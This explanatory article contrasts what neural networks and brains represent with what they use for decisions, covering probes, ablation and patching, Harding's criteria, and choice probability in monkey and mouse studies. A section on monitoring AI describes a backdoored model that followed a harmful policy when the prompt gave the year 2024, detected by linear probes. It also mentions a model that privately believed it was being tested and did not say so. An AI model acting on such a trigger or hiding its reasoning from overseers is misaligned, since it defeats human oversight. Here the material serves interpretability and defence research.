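# What a Network Represents and What It Uses to Decide: Tests from Neuroscience and Their Use in AI Interpretability

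## What is the difference between representing something and using it?

A brain or an artificial neural network represents something, in the weak sense, when its internal activity carries information about that thing. It uses that information when changing the information inside the system would change a decision in the way we would expect from its content. A system can represent something without using it. Researchers can often tell what a person is looking at from activity in a brain area, or what a prompt is about from activity in one layer of a language model, even when behaviour does not depend on that activity. Neuroscientists have worked on this difference since the 1990s. Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of AI models, encountered it later but has an advantage, because researchers can record every internal number in an artificial network and change any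 of them.

### Activity in brains and in networks

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it emits per second. Its tuning is how its average firing rate depends on the stimulus. A neuron in the middle temporal area (MT), a part of the visual cortex that responds to motion, might fire 60 times a second while dots drift upwards and 10 times while they drift downwards. Anyone who knows the neuron's tuning can guess the direction from its firing rate. This is an example of decoding, which means predicting a stimulus, a choice or some other property from recorded activity.

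A neuron's tuning does not by itself determine what its activity represents. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, gives the example of simple cells in the primary visual cortex, which respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Their firing correlates simultaneously with edges in the image, boundaries between objects and surface texture.

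An artificial network consists of units, each of which computes a number from a weighted combination of the numbers it receives. The units stand in layers. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at a given layer and position. Most current language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute an activation for every token at every layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, describe the residual stream, the running vector to which a transformer's layers add. Each layer takes the current vector and adds two things to it: the output of an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a small network (an MLP) that works on each token separately. After ℓ layers the vector is therefore

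h(ℓ) = h(0) + the sum, over layers 1 to ℓ, of (attention output + MLP output),

where h(0) encodes the input tokens themselves. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. A researcher should expect to find leftovers there, information that served an earlier step and that no later layer picks up.

To look for information in a network's activations, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from them. A linear probe, the most common kind, multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples and then count how often the probe is right on new ones. This score is a readout, a measurement that the researcher computes. The network's later layers combine the same activations using their own weights, called reading weights,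 which may differ from the probe's.

Three interventions change activations while the network runs. In ablation, the researcher sets a unit to zero or to its average value, or removes the activation's component along one direction. Activation patching copies part of the activation from a run on one input into a run on another. If the output moves towards the answer for the first input, the copied part matters. Steering adds αv to the activation h, where v is a chosen direction and α sets the strength. The direction is often the average activation on one kind of text minus the average on another, for example prompts that a model refuses minus similar prompts that it answers. Barez and colleagues report that moving activations along this "refusal" direction can strongly change whether a model refuses.

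### A network with two units

A very small network is enough to make probes and interventions give different results. Its 100 inputs are 45 red squares, 45 blue circles, 5 blue squares and 5 red circles, so shape and colour agree on 90 of them (red goes with square, blue with circle). Unit A is +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and unit B is +1 for red and −1 for blue. The output is the sign of A, where plus means "square", and B has no connection to the output.

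| | Unit A (copies shape) | Unit B (copies colour) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a shape probe | 100% | 90% |
| Accuracy of a colour probe | 90% | 100% |
| Outputs that change when the unit's sign flips | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

A probe decodes colour perfectly from B, yet removing B changes no output. The network represents colour and does not use it. B even predicts the output on 90 items, merely because colour goes with shape. (Choice probability, a statistic with which neuroscientists relate a neuron's activity to an animal's choices, holds the stimulus fixed to exclude agreement of this sort.)

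Unit A can mislead in a different way. A colour probe on A scores 90% because shape predicts colour in these items, even though A never received colour. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) distinguishes a response that is sensitive to a feature from one that is specific to it or invariant to other features. A is sensitive to colour across all 100 items, but among the squares alone it stays at +1 whatever the colour.

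Interventions can mislead as well. Suppose a researcher believes that A stands for colour, and patches A from a blue circle into the run on a red square. The output flips from "square" to "circle", as the researcher would expect, since blue usually goes with circles. But the two items also differ in shape, so the flip doesn't show that A stands for colour. A blue square is a better donor because it differs from the red square only in colour. A is +1 for both squares, so the patch doesn't change the output. The researcher can tell whether A stands for shape or colour only by using the 10 items on which the two disagree.

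Real networks show the same difference. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranks a language model's internal features by the weight a probe gives them and, separately, by how strongly they affect the model's answer of true or false. Many of the features that the probe relied on had little effect on the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse in image models that count objects. Patching certain activations changed the predicted count, although probes could recover little about the count from those activations.

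### Four claims under one word

A researcher who says that a network "represents" colour may mean any of four things, each of which needs different evidence: the network contains information about colour, later stages read that information, it affects the decision being studied, or it plays the role that the label "colour" suggests.

Information is present in a signal if the two are statistically related, which is an easy condition to meet. The output of the retina, for example, already carries the identity of the objects in view. Baker and colleagues therefore place two further conditions between presence and use. Information must be useful, meaning that it bears on the system's goals, and it must be in a usable format, meaning that later stages could extract it. The retina's information about objects is not in a usable format, because the brain has to process it a good deal further before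 a linear decoder can recover what the object is. A rat's detailed record of the texture of maze walls might be in a usable format but not be useful, at least until the rat starts looking for a place to climb out. Linear decoding, a standard test in both neuroscience and AI interpretability, tests for usable format. A good score shows that a later stage could extract the information with one weighted sum, but not whether any stage does.

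Whether later stages read the information depends on the connections. In the toy network, the weight from B to the output is zero, so inspecting the weights shows that the output does not read B. Even when a later stage does read something, behaviour need not change. Baker and colleagues mention neurons in the prefrontal cortex that hold an item in working memory. The memory system uses their activity even if the item never becomes relevant to any action. Similarly, if the toy network's output is changed to the sign of A + 0.5B, the output stage reads colour, but A is always +1 or −1 and B can shift the total by only half a unit, so shape determines every output and removing B still changes none of them.

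To show that information is used in a particular decision, the researcher has to change the information and see whether the decision changes. Neuroscientists think MT helps a monkey judge motion largely because interventions on MT alter the monkey's judgements. Other areas may carry information about the same moving dots without contributing to the judgement. A null result is harder to interpret, because either the information isn't used or something else may have compensated for its loss. In the modified network, removing B doesn't change the output while A works, but when A is set to zero the output follows colour. Barez and colleagues give the same warning about redundant pathways in language models.

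The claim about role is that a unit's label correctly describes what the unit does. A unit can drive every decision and still be mislabelled, as A would be if a researcher called it the colour unit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate causal relevance from causal role because an ablation can establish that behaviour depends on a component while several accounts of what the component does fit the result equally well. They recommend stating the supposed operation before the test and deriving from it what should change, where and when, and what should stay the same. Identifying a role can be slow. Biologists have known for decades that the frog's optic tectum, a midbrain structure, responds to moving dark spots and mediates the capture of prey, but they still debate what exactly its activity represents.

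### Harding's criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) turned distinctions of this kind into tests for language models. Harding reserves "representation" for a stronger sense than the weak one, with three requirements. The pattern of activations across a task's inputs must carry information about the property. The system must use that information to perform the task. And it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property.

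A probe is enough for the information criterion. Harding measures information as mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the property. A probe's average loss on new inputs gives an upper bound on the uncertainty that remains, so a good probe gives a lower bound on the information. In the toy network, B carries one full bit about colour and A carries about 0.53, so both would meet a lenient threshold.

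Showing that a system uses information requires an intervention. Harding's ablate intervention makes an activation less informative about the property for every probe that might plausibly resemble the way later layers extract it, while barely changing the predictions of probes for other properties. If the output then gets worse "in an expected way", the system was using the information. For example, a model continuing "the man with the children" might put 99% on "is" and 1% on "are". If it relies on the information that the subject is singular, removing that information should push the two verbs towards 50% each. A shift to 99% "was" and 1% "were" might also count as worse performance, but the model would still be choosing the singular, so the researcher should conclude that the intervention had damaged something else.

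To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT, a language model from 2018, wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. The model may have represented the noun "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher would alter the activation until the probes classify the word as a noun, keep the rest as constant as possible, and check whether the model now gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical.

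Correlation can only show that a network meets the information criterion. A probe's success does not involve the network's later layers, so it cannot show whether they use the information. Correlation also cannot show that a representation is wrong. Baker and colleagues describe a person in prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for an object on the right. The person's visual activity carries as much information about the object's position as before, because the flipped image fully determines the original. We can call that activity mistaken only if we know what later stages do with it.

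In the toy network, A passes these tests as a representation of shape but fails them as a representation of colour. A is +1 on a blue square. If A represented colour, with +1 for red, that value would be an error, and changing it to −1 should improve the output. Instead, the network answers "circle". Now suppose a blurred square leaves A at −1. Setting A to +1 restores the right answer, as it should if A had misrepresented the shape.

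Harding offers the tests as ideals that experiments approximate, since nobody can try every plausible probe or hold every other property constant. Unit A encodes shape and colour in a single number, so no intervention on A can remove one and spare the other, and the analysis depends on the 10 items where they disagree. If they had agreed on all 100, no experiment on those items could distinguish between them, and Harding accepts that it may then be indeterminate which property a network represents. Philosophers have raised related objections to brain decoding. Baker and colleagues do not make actual use the standard for every purpose, because engineers who build a brain–computer interface typically start from whatever signals a decoder can pick up, whether or not the brain currently uses them.

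### Why the difference matters for monitoring AI

AI companies have begun to monitor what happens inside their models, and a monitor is more useful if it tracks the model's own state than if it only picks up what is in the prompt. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why the AI company Anthropic is interested in such tools: as models become more capable, they may do more of their reasoning without writing it out, and checks on their text will then catch less. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than its earlier models at solving problems without written reasoning. Activations can reveal what the text omits. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translated activations into English and found cases in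 which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it in its text. They supported these findings with independent methods.

However, a monitor can score well without adding anything to what the prompt text already provides. Suppose a company trains a probe for harmful intent on activations from harmful and harmless prompts. The activations carry the topic of the prompt, and a probe that picks up the topic will do well. A filter that reads the prompt directly will also do well, with less computation. Researchers can check for this with an input-only baseline, a predictor that receives the same text as the model but none of its activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) includes a baseline that uses word counts to predict whether the prompt is unsafe. It learns one weight per word, just as the probe learns one weight per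 number in the activation.

In the toy network, a monitor could predict the output from B and be right on 90 items out of 100, but it would be reporting the colour of the input. All ten errors would fall on the blue squares and red circles, where colour does not predict the network's answer.

Some monitors can work even if the model does not use the information they read. Barez and colleagues describe a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) of a model that behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and followed a harmful policy when it gave 2024. They built a linear detector from pairs of texts that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, such as a question about whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. The detector distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%, where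 50% is chance. A detector based on word counts from the same pairs could hardly have done that. Detecting a correlation may be enough for a monitor, as long as the correlation holds outside the laboratory. A monitor that reads information the model uses is less exposed to that risk, because a decision the model makes through that information cannot change unless the information changes too.

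## How is choice probability measured, and what does it show?

Choice probability measures how well a single neuron's activity predicts an animal's choice when the stimulus stays the same. Neuroscientists introduced it in the 1990s to study whether monkeys rely on neurons in area MT when they judge the direction of motion. If a monkey relies on a neuron, chance variation in the neuron's firing should have some effect on the monkey's choice.

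### The random-dot task

In the standard task, a monkey keeps its eyes on a small spot while a patch of dots flickers on the screen. Some of the dots move together in one direction, and the rest appear at random positions. The percentage that move together is called the coherence. After two seconds the dots disappear and two lights come on, one for each possible direction. The monkey answers by looking at one of them and gets a drop of water or juice if it is right. At 0% coherence the dots have no net motion, so neither answer is right and the experimenters reward a random half of the trials.

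When the task is hard, typically at coherences below 10%, a dot almost never keeps moving in the same direction for more than a step or two. The monkey therefore has to combine many brief movements across the patch and can't solve the task by following one dot.

Experimenters fit the task to the neuron they are recording to give it the best chance of affecting the monkey's decision. They place the dots over the neuron's receptive field, the part of the visual field where stimuli affect its firing, and choose the speed that makes it fire most. The dots move either in the neuron's preferred direction, which produces the most spikes, or in the opposite "null" direction.

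### Comparing a neuron with a monkey

*Neuronal correlates of a perceptual decision* (Newsome, Britten and Movshon, 1989) measured the performance of monkeys and their neurons on the same task at the same time. Most of the neurons were at least as sensitive and reliable as the monkey. *The Analysis of Visual Motion* (Britten, Shadlen and colleagues, 1992) gives a fuller account, based on 216 MT neurons in three monkeys.

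To measure the monkey's sensitivity, the researchers counted its correct answers at each coherence. To measure the neuron's sensitivity, they needed a rule for turning spike counts into answers. They imagined an observer who receives two spike counts, one from the recorded neuron and one from an otherwise identical neuron with the opposite preferred direction, and picks the preferred direction of the neuron that fired more. For one recorded neuron, this observer would be right 51% of the time at 0.8% coherence and 99% of the time at 12.8%.

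They then fitted the same type of curve to the neuron's results and to the monkey's:

p = 1 − 0.5 exp[−(c/α)^β],

where p is the proportion of correct answers, c is the coherence and β sets how steeply performance improves. The threshold α is the coherence at which p reaches 1 − 0.5/e, or about 82%. It was 4.4% for the neuron just mentioned and 6.1% for the monkey in the same session. Across all 216 neurons, the neuron's threshold was on average 1.19 times the monkey's, and for 109 of them the two curves were statistically indistinguishable.

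MT neurons carry enough information to support the monkey's performance, but the monkey might not use it. In one session the neuron's threshold was 4.7% and the monkey's was 13.0%, so the monkey was clearly not using all the information that neuron carried. After Britten and colleagues allowed for differences between animals and between stimuli, a neuron's threshold explained only another 2% of the variance in the monkey's threshold in the same session. This is not surprising, because the neurons differ a great deal in sensitivity while the monkey's performance on a given stimulus is fairly constant. Comparing average sensitivities therefore cannot identify the neurons that contribute to a decision.

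### Definition and calculation

Britten, Newsome and colleagues (1996), in *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons in macaque MT*, looked instead at variation from trial to trial. When the motion is weak, a monkey that sees the same stimulus many times will choose one direction on some trials and the other on the rest. The neuron's spike count also varies across these trials. If the monkey relies on the neuron, it should choose the neuron's preferred direction more often on trials when the neuron happens to fire more.

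To calculate choice probability, a researcher takes the trials with one stimulus and sorts them by choice. Let x₁, …, xₘ be the spike counts on the m trials that ended in a choice of the preferred direction, and y₁, …, yₙ the counts on the n trials that ended in a choice of the null direction. Then

CP = (number of pairs with x > y + ½ × number of pairs with x = y) / (m × n).

Choice probability is the chance that a neuron's spike count on a random preferred-choice trial exceeds its count on a random null-choice trial, with ties counting as half.

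Suppose the neuron fired 12, 15 and 18 spikes before choices of the preferred direction and 10, 13 and 14 before choices of the null direction. Matching each preferred-choice count with each null-choice count gives nine pairs. The 12 exceeds only the 10, while 15 and 18 each exceed all three null-choice counts. The preferred-choice count is therefore higher in 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 of the 9 pairs, which gives a choice probability of about 0.78.

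The formal definition uses an ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic), which shows how well a cut-off separates two groups. For a cut-off of k spikes, let H(k) be the proportion of preferred-choice trials with more than k spikes and F(k) the same proportion for null-choice trials. As k falls, the point (F, H) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and choice probability is the area under its path:

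CP = ∫₀¹ H dF.

In the example, the curve first rises to H = 2/3 as the cut-off passes 18 and 15. It then moves right to F = 2/3 as the cut-off passes 14 and 13, rises to H = 1 at 12, and moves right to F = 1 at 10. The area is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1 = 7/9, as before.

A choice probability of 0.5 means the spike counts do not help predict the choice, and 1 means they separate the two choices perfectly. Below 0.5, the neuron tends to fire more before choices of its null direction. Values near 0.5 correspond to small differences in firing. For example, if the counts before each choice are normally distributed with the same spread, a choice probability of 0.55 means the two averages differ by about 0.18 standard deviations.

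Six trials are far too few. If the neuron's firing were unrelated to the choice, all 20 ways of dividing the six counts into two groups of three would be equally likely, and 4 of them would give a value of 7/9 or more. Britten and colleagues tested significance similarly, by shuffling the choices 2,000 times, and found that estimates became reliable only with roughly 100 trials for each choice.

### Why the stimulus has to stay the same

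If the stimulus varies, a neuron can predict choices merely because both depend on it. Suppose a neuron always fires 20 spikes for upward motion and 10 for downward motion, and the monkey answers correctly on 90% of trials in each direction. If a researcher pools equal numbers of trials from the two directions, the neuron fired 20 spikes on 90% of the trials that ended in "up" and on 10% of those that ended in "down". The "up" trial has the higher count in 81% of pairs, and 18% are ties, which count as half, so the calculation gives 0.90. For upward motion alone, every pair is a tie and the result is 0.5.

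Stimuli with the same coherence and direction can differ in where the dots appear. One trial may by chance contain slightly more upward motion, which could increase both the firing of an "up" neuron and the chance of an "up" choice. To check whether this explained choice probability, Britten and colleagues showed some monkeys exactly the same dots on every trial. For 24 neurons, they interleaved these trials with ordinary ones, in which the dots varied, all at 0% coherence. Choice probability did not differ significantly between the two.

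A monkey makes both choices often enough to compare them only when the stimulus is weak, and even then each stimulus yields few trials, so researchers often pool trials with different stimuli. They first convert each spike count to a z-score by subtracting the neuron's mean count for that stimulus and dividing by the standard deviation. This removes the neuron's average response to each stimulus, but it assumes that the neuron's relation to the choice is the same for every stimulus. In MT, choice probability did not depend significantly on coherence, but it was slightly lower for motion in the null direction. Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner, in *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses*, point out that a single number for each neuron does not describe such changes.

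Pooling z-scores can also make choice probability look too small if the monkey strongly favours one answer for some stimuli. Suppose a neuron fires d standard deviations more before "up" choices than before "down" choices for each of two stimuli. The monkey chooses "up" on 90% of trials with the first stimulus and on 10% of trials with the second. The mean firing rate for the first stimulus is then close to the mean for its "up" trials, so their z-scores average only 0.1d. With the second stimulus, most trials are "down" trials, and their z-scores average −0.1d. After pooling, the average difference between "up" and "down" trials is 0.36d instead of d. A choice probability of 0.60 for each stimulus would fall to about 0.54.

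### Choice probability in MT

In their 1996 study, Britten and colleagues pooled data from 299 MT neurons in four monkeys. Choice probability was between 0.55 and 0.56 for motion in the preferred direction and for 0% coherence, and 0.534 for motion in the null direction. All three values were reliably above 0.5. On average, neurons fired about 7% more on trials when the monkey chose their preferred direction.

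Choice probability varied widely between neurons. One neuron had a value of 0.78 at 0% coherence, although values that high usually came from small numbers of trials. For each type of motion, between 25% and 29% of neurons had a choice probability significantly different from 0.5, most of them in the expected direction. The differences between neurons were partly real, since choice probabilities calculated separately from odd-numbered and even-numbered trials had a correlation of about 0.5.

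If choice probability reflects a neuron's contribution to the judgement, it should fall when the neuron becomes less relevant. For 33 neurons, the researchers moved the dots out of the receptive field, and choice probability fell to slightly below 0.5. For 45 neurons, they left the dots in place but had the monkey judge motion along an axis roughly perpendicular to the neuron's preferred axis. The neurons carried less information about motion along this new axis, and choice probability fell but stayed above 0.5.

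Choice probability was just as high at 0% coherence as for motion in the preferred direction, which suggests that changes in attention do not explain it. Such changes could raise choice probability above 0.5 if, on more attentive trials, the monkey was more often right and the neuron distinguished the two directions better. This explanation does not apply at 0% coherence, where there is no right answer.

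More sensitive neurons tended to have higher choice probabilities, but mainly in two of the four monkeys. The correlation between a neuron's threshold and its choice probability was −0.33 overall, −0.56 in those two monkeys, and close to zero in the other two.

Britten and colleagues concluded that the monkeys probably pooled signals from many MT neurons, since a decision based on only a few would produce much higher choice probabilities. They also thought the influence ran from MT to the decision, because at 0% coherence, firing rates on trials with different choices diverged within about 50 milliseconds of the start of the neurons' response, and the difference then stayed constant. They had expected the difference to build up gradually if the decision were affecting MT.

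Neuroscientists still disagree about this interpretation. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (2026) describes two alternatives. The decision may feed back to sensory neurons, or a third factor, such as reward or movement planning, may affect both. A neuron may also predict choices because its random variation is partly shared with other neurons. Leon and Shadlen (1998), in *Exploring the Neurophysiology of Decisions*, argue that some sharing is necessary, because a decision that draws on many neurons would otherwise show no consistent relation to any one of them.

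Choice probability also doesn't establish a neuron's role in the decision. Leon and Shadlen contrast motion-sensitive neurons in visual cortex with neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which fire when a monkey plans an eye movement to a particular place. The motion-sensitive neurons stop responding when the dots disappear, although the monkey still remembers its decision, so Leon and Shadlen think these neurons supply the evidence and the decision forms elsewhere. Activity in LIP neurons reflects both the strength of the motion and the planned eye movement, and it can predict the monkey's answer seconds before its eyes move. Both kinds of neuron predict choices, but a high choice probability in LIP may partly reflect a decision the monkey has already made.

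### Results from 59 studies

Other researchers have since measured choice probability in many tasks and visual areas, and their results vary widely, even among studies that look equivalent. To find out why, Pletenev, Born and colleagues (*Reassessing Choice Probability*, 2026) did a meta-analysis of 150 estimates from 59 studies of macaques.

Comparisons across studies and within individual studies confirmed that choice probability is higher for more sensitive neurons. With sensitivity controlled for, choice probability was very consistent across tasks and brain areas. A researcher who finds a higher choice probability in one area than in another should therefore first check whether the neurons in the first area were more sensitive.

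The first of two exceptions was the primary visual cortex (V1), where choice probabilities were lower. But monkeys rely heavily on V1, since most of the visual information that reaches later areas of the cortex passes through it. So a low choice probability is weak evidence that an area is unimportant.

*Dissociation of choice formation and choice-correlated activity in macaque visual cortex* (Goris, Ziemba and colleagues, 2017) gives another reason for caution. It reports recordings from V1 and the neighbouring area V2 in two monkeys judging fine differences in orientation. Both monkeys and their neurons were highly sensitive to these differences, but neural activity correlated with choices in only one monkey. Either the two monkeys relied on different neurons, or an animal can use these neurons without their activity clearly correlating with its choices.

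The second exception was bistable stimuli, which a viewer can see in two ways and which gave higher choice probabilities. In binocular rivalry, for example, each eye receives a different image and the viewer sees one and then the other. Leon and Shadlen describe a neuron in the inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, that fired strongly when a monkey reported seeing a face, even though the competing image was in front of its other eye throughout. Pletenev and colleagues think the higher values for bistable stimuli strengthen the link between choice probability and subjective perception.

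Stimulus duration also had a significant effect on choice probability. Pletenev and colleagues take this as evidence for models with substantial feedback and against strictly feedforward models, in which signals run only from sensory areas towards the decision. Their result weakens Britten and colleagues' argument from the early onset of choice-related activity in MT, but it does not rule out a feedforward contribution.

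### A map of the mouse brain

Most studies of choice probability cover one or two brain areas, which experimenters chose because they expected to find something there. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Angelaki, Benson and colleagues, 2025) instead reports recordings from a grid of probes covering 279 areas. Twelve laboratories in the International Brain Laboratory collaboration trained 139 mice on the same task and recorded 621,733 units, which are groups of spikes that software assigns to a common source. A unit can contain spikes from several neurons, so the main analyses used only 62,857 well-isolated neurons in 201 regions.

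In the task, a pattern appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a wheel with its front paws to move the pattern to the centre. The contrast ranges from 100% down to 0%, where nothing is visible. The pattern appears on one side on 80% of trials for a while, then the favoured side switches. Mice learn to exploit this bias. At 0% contrast, they still chose the rewarded side 59% of the time. Overall, they were right on about 81% of trials.

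The stimulus, the choice and the currently favoured side therefore tend to agree, and a neuron related to one of them will seem to be related to the others. Angelaki and colleagues used several methods, two of which treat this problem differently. Their decoder predicts one variable, such as the choice, from a weighted sum of the spike counts of all the neurons recorded together in a region. It makes no allowance for the other variables. Their single-cell test compares a neuron's spike counts on trials that differ in only one variable. To test for choice, it compares left and right choices separately within each combination of the other variables and then adds up the results:

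P = Σⱼ Uⱼ / Σⱼ n₁ⱼn₂ⱼ,

where n₁ⱼ and n₂ⱼ are the numbers of left and right choices in combination j, and Uⱼ is the number of pairs in which one choice has the higher spike count. This is closely related to choice probability. Since it never compares trials from different combinations, it also avoids the distortion that z-scores can introduce.

| Variable | Regions with a significant result: decoder | Regions with a significant result: single-cell test |
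|---|---|---|
| Side of the stimulus | 40 of 201 | 19 of 201 |
| Choice | 172 of 201 | 120 of 201 |
| Feedback (reward or error) | 198 of 201 | 193 of 201 |
| Wheel speed | 163 of 201 | not tested |

With both methods, choice-related activity appeared in far more regions than stimulus-related activity. In the single-cell test, 4% of all neurons had activity related to the choice in the 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved, and 0.5% had activity related to the side of the stimulus in the 100 milliseconds after it appeared. Choice-related activity was relatively weak in many areas of the cortex, and some of the strongest was in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum.

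The decoder can find "choice" in a region that contains only information about the stimulus, because mice usually choose correctly. The decoder's significance test does not prevent this. It compares the decoder's score on the real choices with its scores on simulated choices, which a model of the mouse generates from a different sequence of stimuli. This guards against slow drifts in the recordings, but stimulus information alone can still produce a higher score on the real choices, because only those depend on the stimuli the mouse saw.

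The decoder found choice in 52 more regions than the single-cell test did. Confounding is probably only part of the reason, because a decoder can also combine weak signals from many neurons that are each too noisy to pass a single-cell test.

Even when the stimulus is held constant, activity just before a movement may reflect preparation to move. In the monkey task, the dots stay on for two seconds and the monkey answers afterwards, but a mouse can turn the wheel as soon as it sees the pattern. Angelaki and colleagues accept that the choice-related activity they report may reflect forming a decision, preparing a movement or copies of the motor command.

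Angelaki and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a limited set of brain systems supports a given behaviour. Recordings alone do not justify that conclusion. Activity in 120 regions predicts the choice, but many of those regions could carry copies of a decision that depends on far fewer. The paper itself cites experiments in which silencing a decision-related region had little effect on behaviour.

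## Why can a neuron that the brain does not read still predict the choice?

Two neurons in the same area that receive some of the same inputs tend to fire more than usual on the same trials, even when the stimulus does not change. Neuroscientists call this shared variation "noise correlation." Suppose the brain reads one of the two neurons and ignores the other. The ignored neuron will still predict the choice, because it tends to fire more on the trials when the other neuron does. A neuron can also predict a choice because the decision itself, or preparation for the movement that reports it, changes the neuron's firing.

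### From reading weights to choice probability

Haefner and colleagues (2013), in *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability*, worked out how choice probability depends on reading weights and noise correlations. They used the standard model of a simple decision, in which the brain adds up the responses of many neurons and compares the total with a threshold. The derivation below follows Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*.

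Let r₁, …, r_N be the spike counts of N neurons on one trial, and w₁, …, w_N the reading weights. The decision variable is

d = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_N r_N = w·r,

and the animal answers "up" if d is above the threshold and "down" if it is below. The stimulus is the same on every trial, so d varies only because the neurons do. Let Sₖⱼ be the covariance between neurons k and j across trials, and Sₖₖ the variance of neuron k. The covariance between neuron k and the decision variable is then

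cov(rₖ, d) = Σⱼ wⱼSₖⱼ = (Sw)ₖ.

The neuron's own weight, wₖ, appears in only one of the N terms. If wₖ is zero, the neuron still covaries with d unless the other terms sum to zero.

The variance of d is the same kind of sum over all pairs of neurons, wᵀSw. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the choice correlation:

Cₖ = (Sw)ₖ / √(Sₖₖ × wᵀSw).

An experimenter sees the animal's choice but not d, so one more step is necessary to get to choice probability. If d is normally distributed and the animal makes both choices equally often, the average d on "up" trials is about 1.6 standard deviations higher than on "down" trials. The neuron's average spike count therefore differs between the two choices by about 1.6Cₖ of its own standard deviations. When the difference is small, each standard deviation adds about 0.28 to choice probability, so

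CP ≈ 0.5 + (√2/π)Cₖ ≈ 0.5 + 0.45Cₖ.

Chicharro and colleagues showed that this last step holds whether the neuron influences the decision variable or the decision variable influences the neuron. They also extended it to stimuli for which the animal favours one answer. If the animal gives that answer on 90% of trials, the 0.45 becomes about 0.55, because the threshold then puts the average values of d for the two answers further apart. They found such an increase in the MT recordings of Britten and colleagues, among the 74 neurons with an average choice probability above 0.5, although it was larger than the threshold alone would produce. The increase is evidence that a continuous quantity lies between the neurons and the choice, but it does not show whether the neurons influence that quantity or the quantity influences the neurons.

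### One hundred neurons

Suppose the brain reads 100 neurons, each with a weight of 1 and a variance of 1, and every pair has a noise correlation of 0.2. A neuron's covariance with d is its own variance plus its covariances with the other 99 neurons, or 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8. The variance of d is 100 × 20.8 = 2,080, so its standard deviation is 45.6. The neuron's choice correlation is therefore 20.8/45.6 = 0.456, which gives a choice probability of about 0.705.

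Another neuron has the same variance and a noise correlation of 0.2 with each of the 100, but a reading weight of zero. Its covariance with d is 100 × 0.2 = 20. Its choice correlation is 20/45.6 = 0.439, and its choice probability is about 0.697.

| Neuron | Covariance with d | Choice correlation | Choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read, noise correlation 0.2 | 20.8 | 0.456 | 0.705 |
| Unread, noise correlation 0.2 with the read neurons | 20 | 0.439 | 0.697 |
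| Unread, noise correlation 0.25 with the read neurons | 25 | 0.548 | 0.747 |
| Read, no noise correlations in the pool | 1 | 0.100 | 0.545 |
| Unread, no noise correlations in the pool | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

An unread neuron can have a higher choice probability than any of the neurons that the brain reads, as the third row shows. Without noise correlations, only the neurons that the brain reads would predict the choice, and each would do so barely above chance. In a pool of 10,000 independent neurons, each read neuron would have a choice probability of about 0.505.

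An experimenter could hardly detect the difference between 0.705 and 0.697. Chicharro and colleagues give the approximate standard error of a choice probability as √(1/[12Kp(1 − p)]), where K is the number of trials and p is the proportion that end in one of the two choices. With 200 trials split evenly, the standard error is about 0.04, five times the difference. Reducing the standard error to 0.004 would take about 20,000 trials. In a pool of 1,000 neurons with the same correlations, the two values would be even closer, at 0.702 and 0.701.

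These choice probabilities are well above the typical MT value of about 0.55, partly because all the neurons in the example favour the same answer. Suppose instead that the brain subtracts the responses of 100 "down" neurons from those of 100 "up" neurons, and that noise correlations are 0.2 within each group and 0.15 between groups. Most of the shared variation then cancels. A neuron that the brain reads has a choice probability of 0.577, and an "up" neuron that it does not read, with the same correlations, has 0.566. If the correlation between groups is also 0.2, these values fall to 0.528 and exactly 0.5.

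Variation that all neurons share equally cannot explain choice probability in a task like this. In their review *Choice (-history) correlations in sensory cortex*, Macke and Nienborg (2019) make a similar point about general changes in an animal's state, such as its motivation. If a change that raises the firing of all neurons together happened to go with "up" choices, it would push choice probability above 0.5 for "up" neurons and below 0.5 for "down" neurons, leaving the average near 0.5.

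### Why the weights are hard to recover

In principle, a researcher can calculate the weights w from the values Cₖ. If σₖ is the standard deviation of neuron k's response, the products σₖCₖ are proportional to (Sw)ₖ. Multiplying the list of these products by the inverse of S therefore gives all the weights, up to a common scale factor.

This requires the full covariance matrix, which covers 4,950 pairs for 100 neurons and about 50 million for 10,000 neurons. Researchers have to record two neurons at the same time to measure their covariance, and the neurons that contribute to a decision may lie in several brain areas. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues point out that as the population grows, the number of covariances increases faster than the number of measurements.

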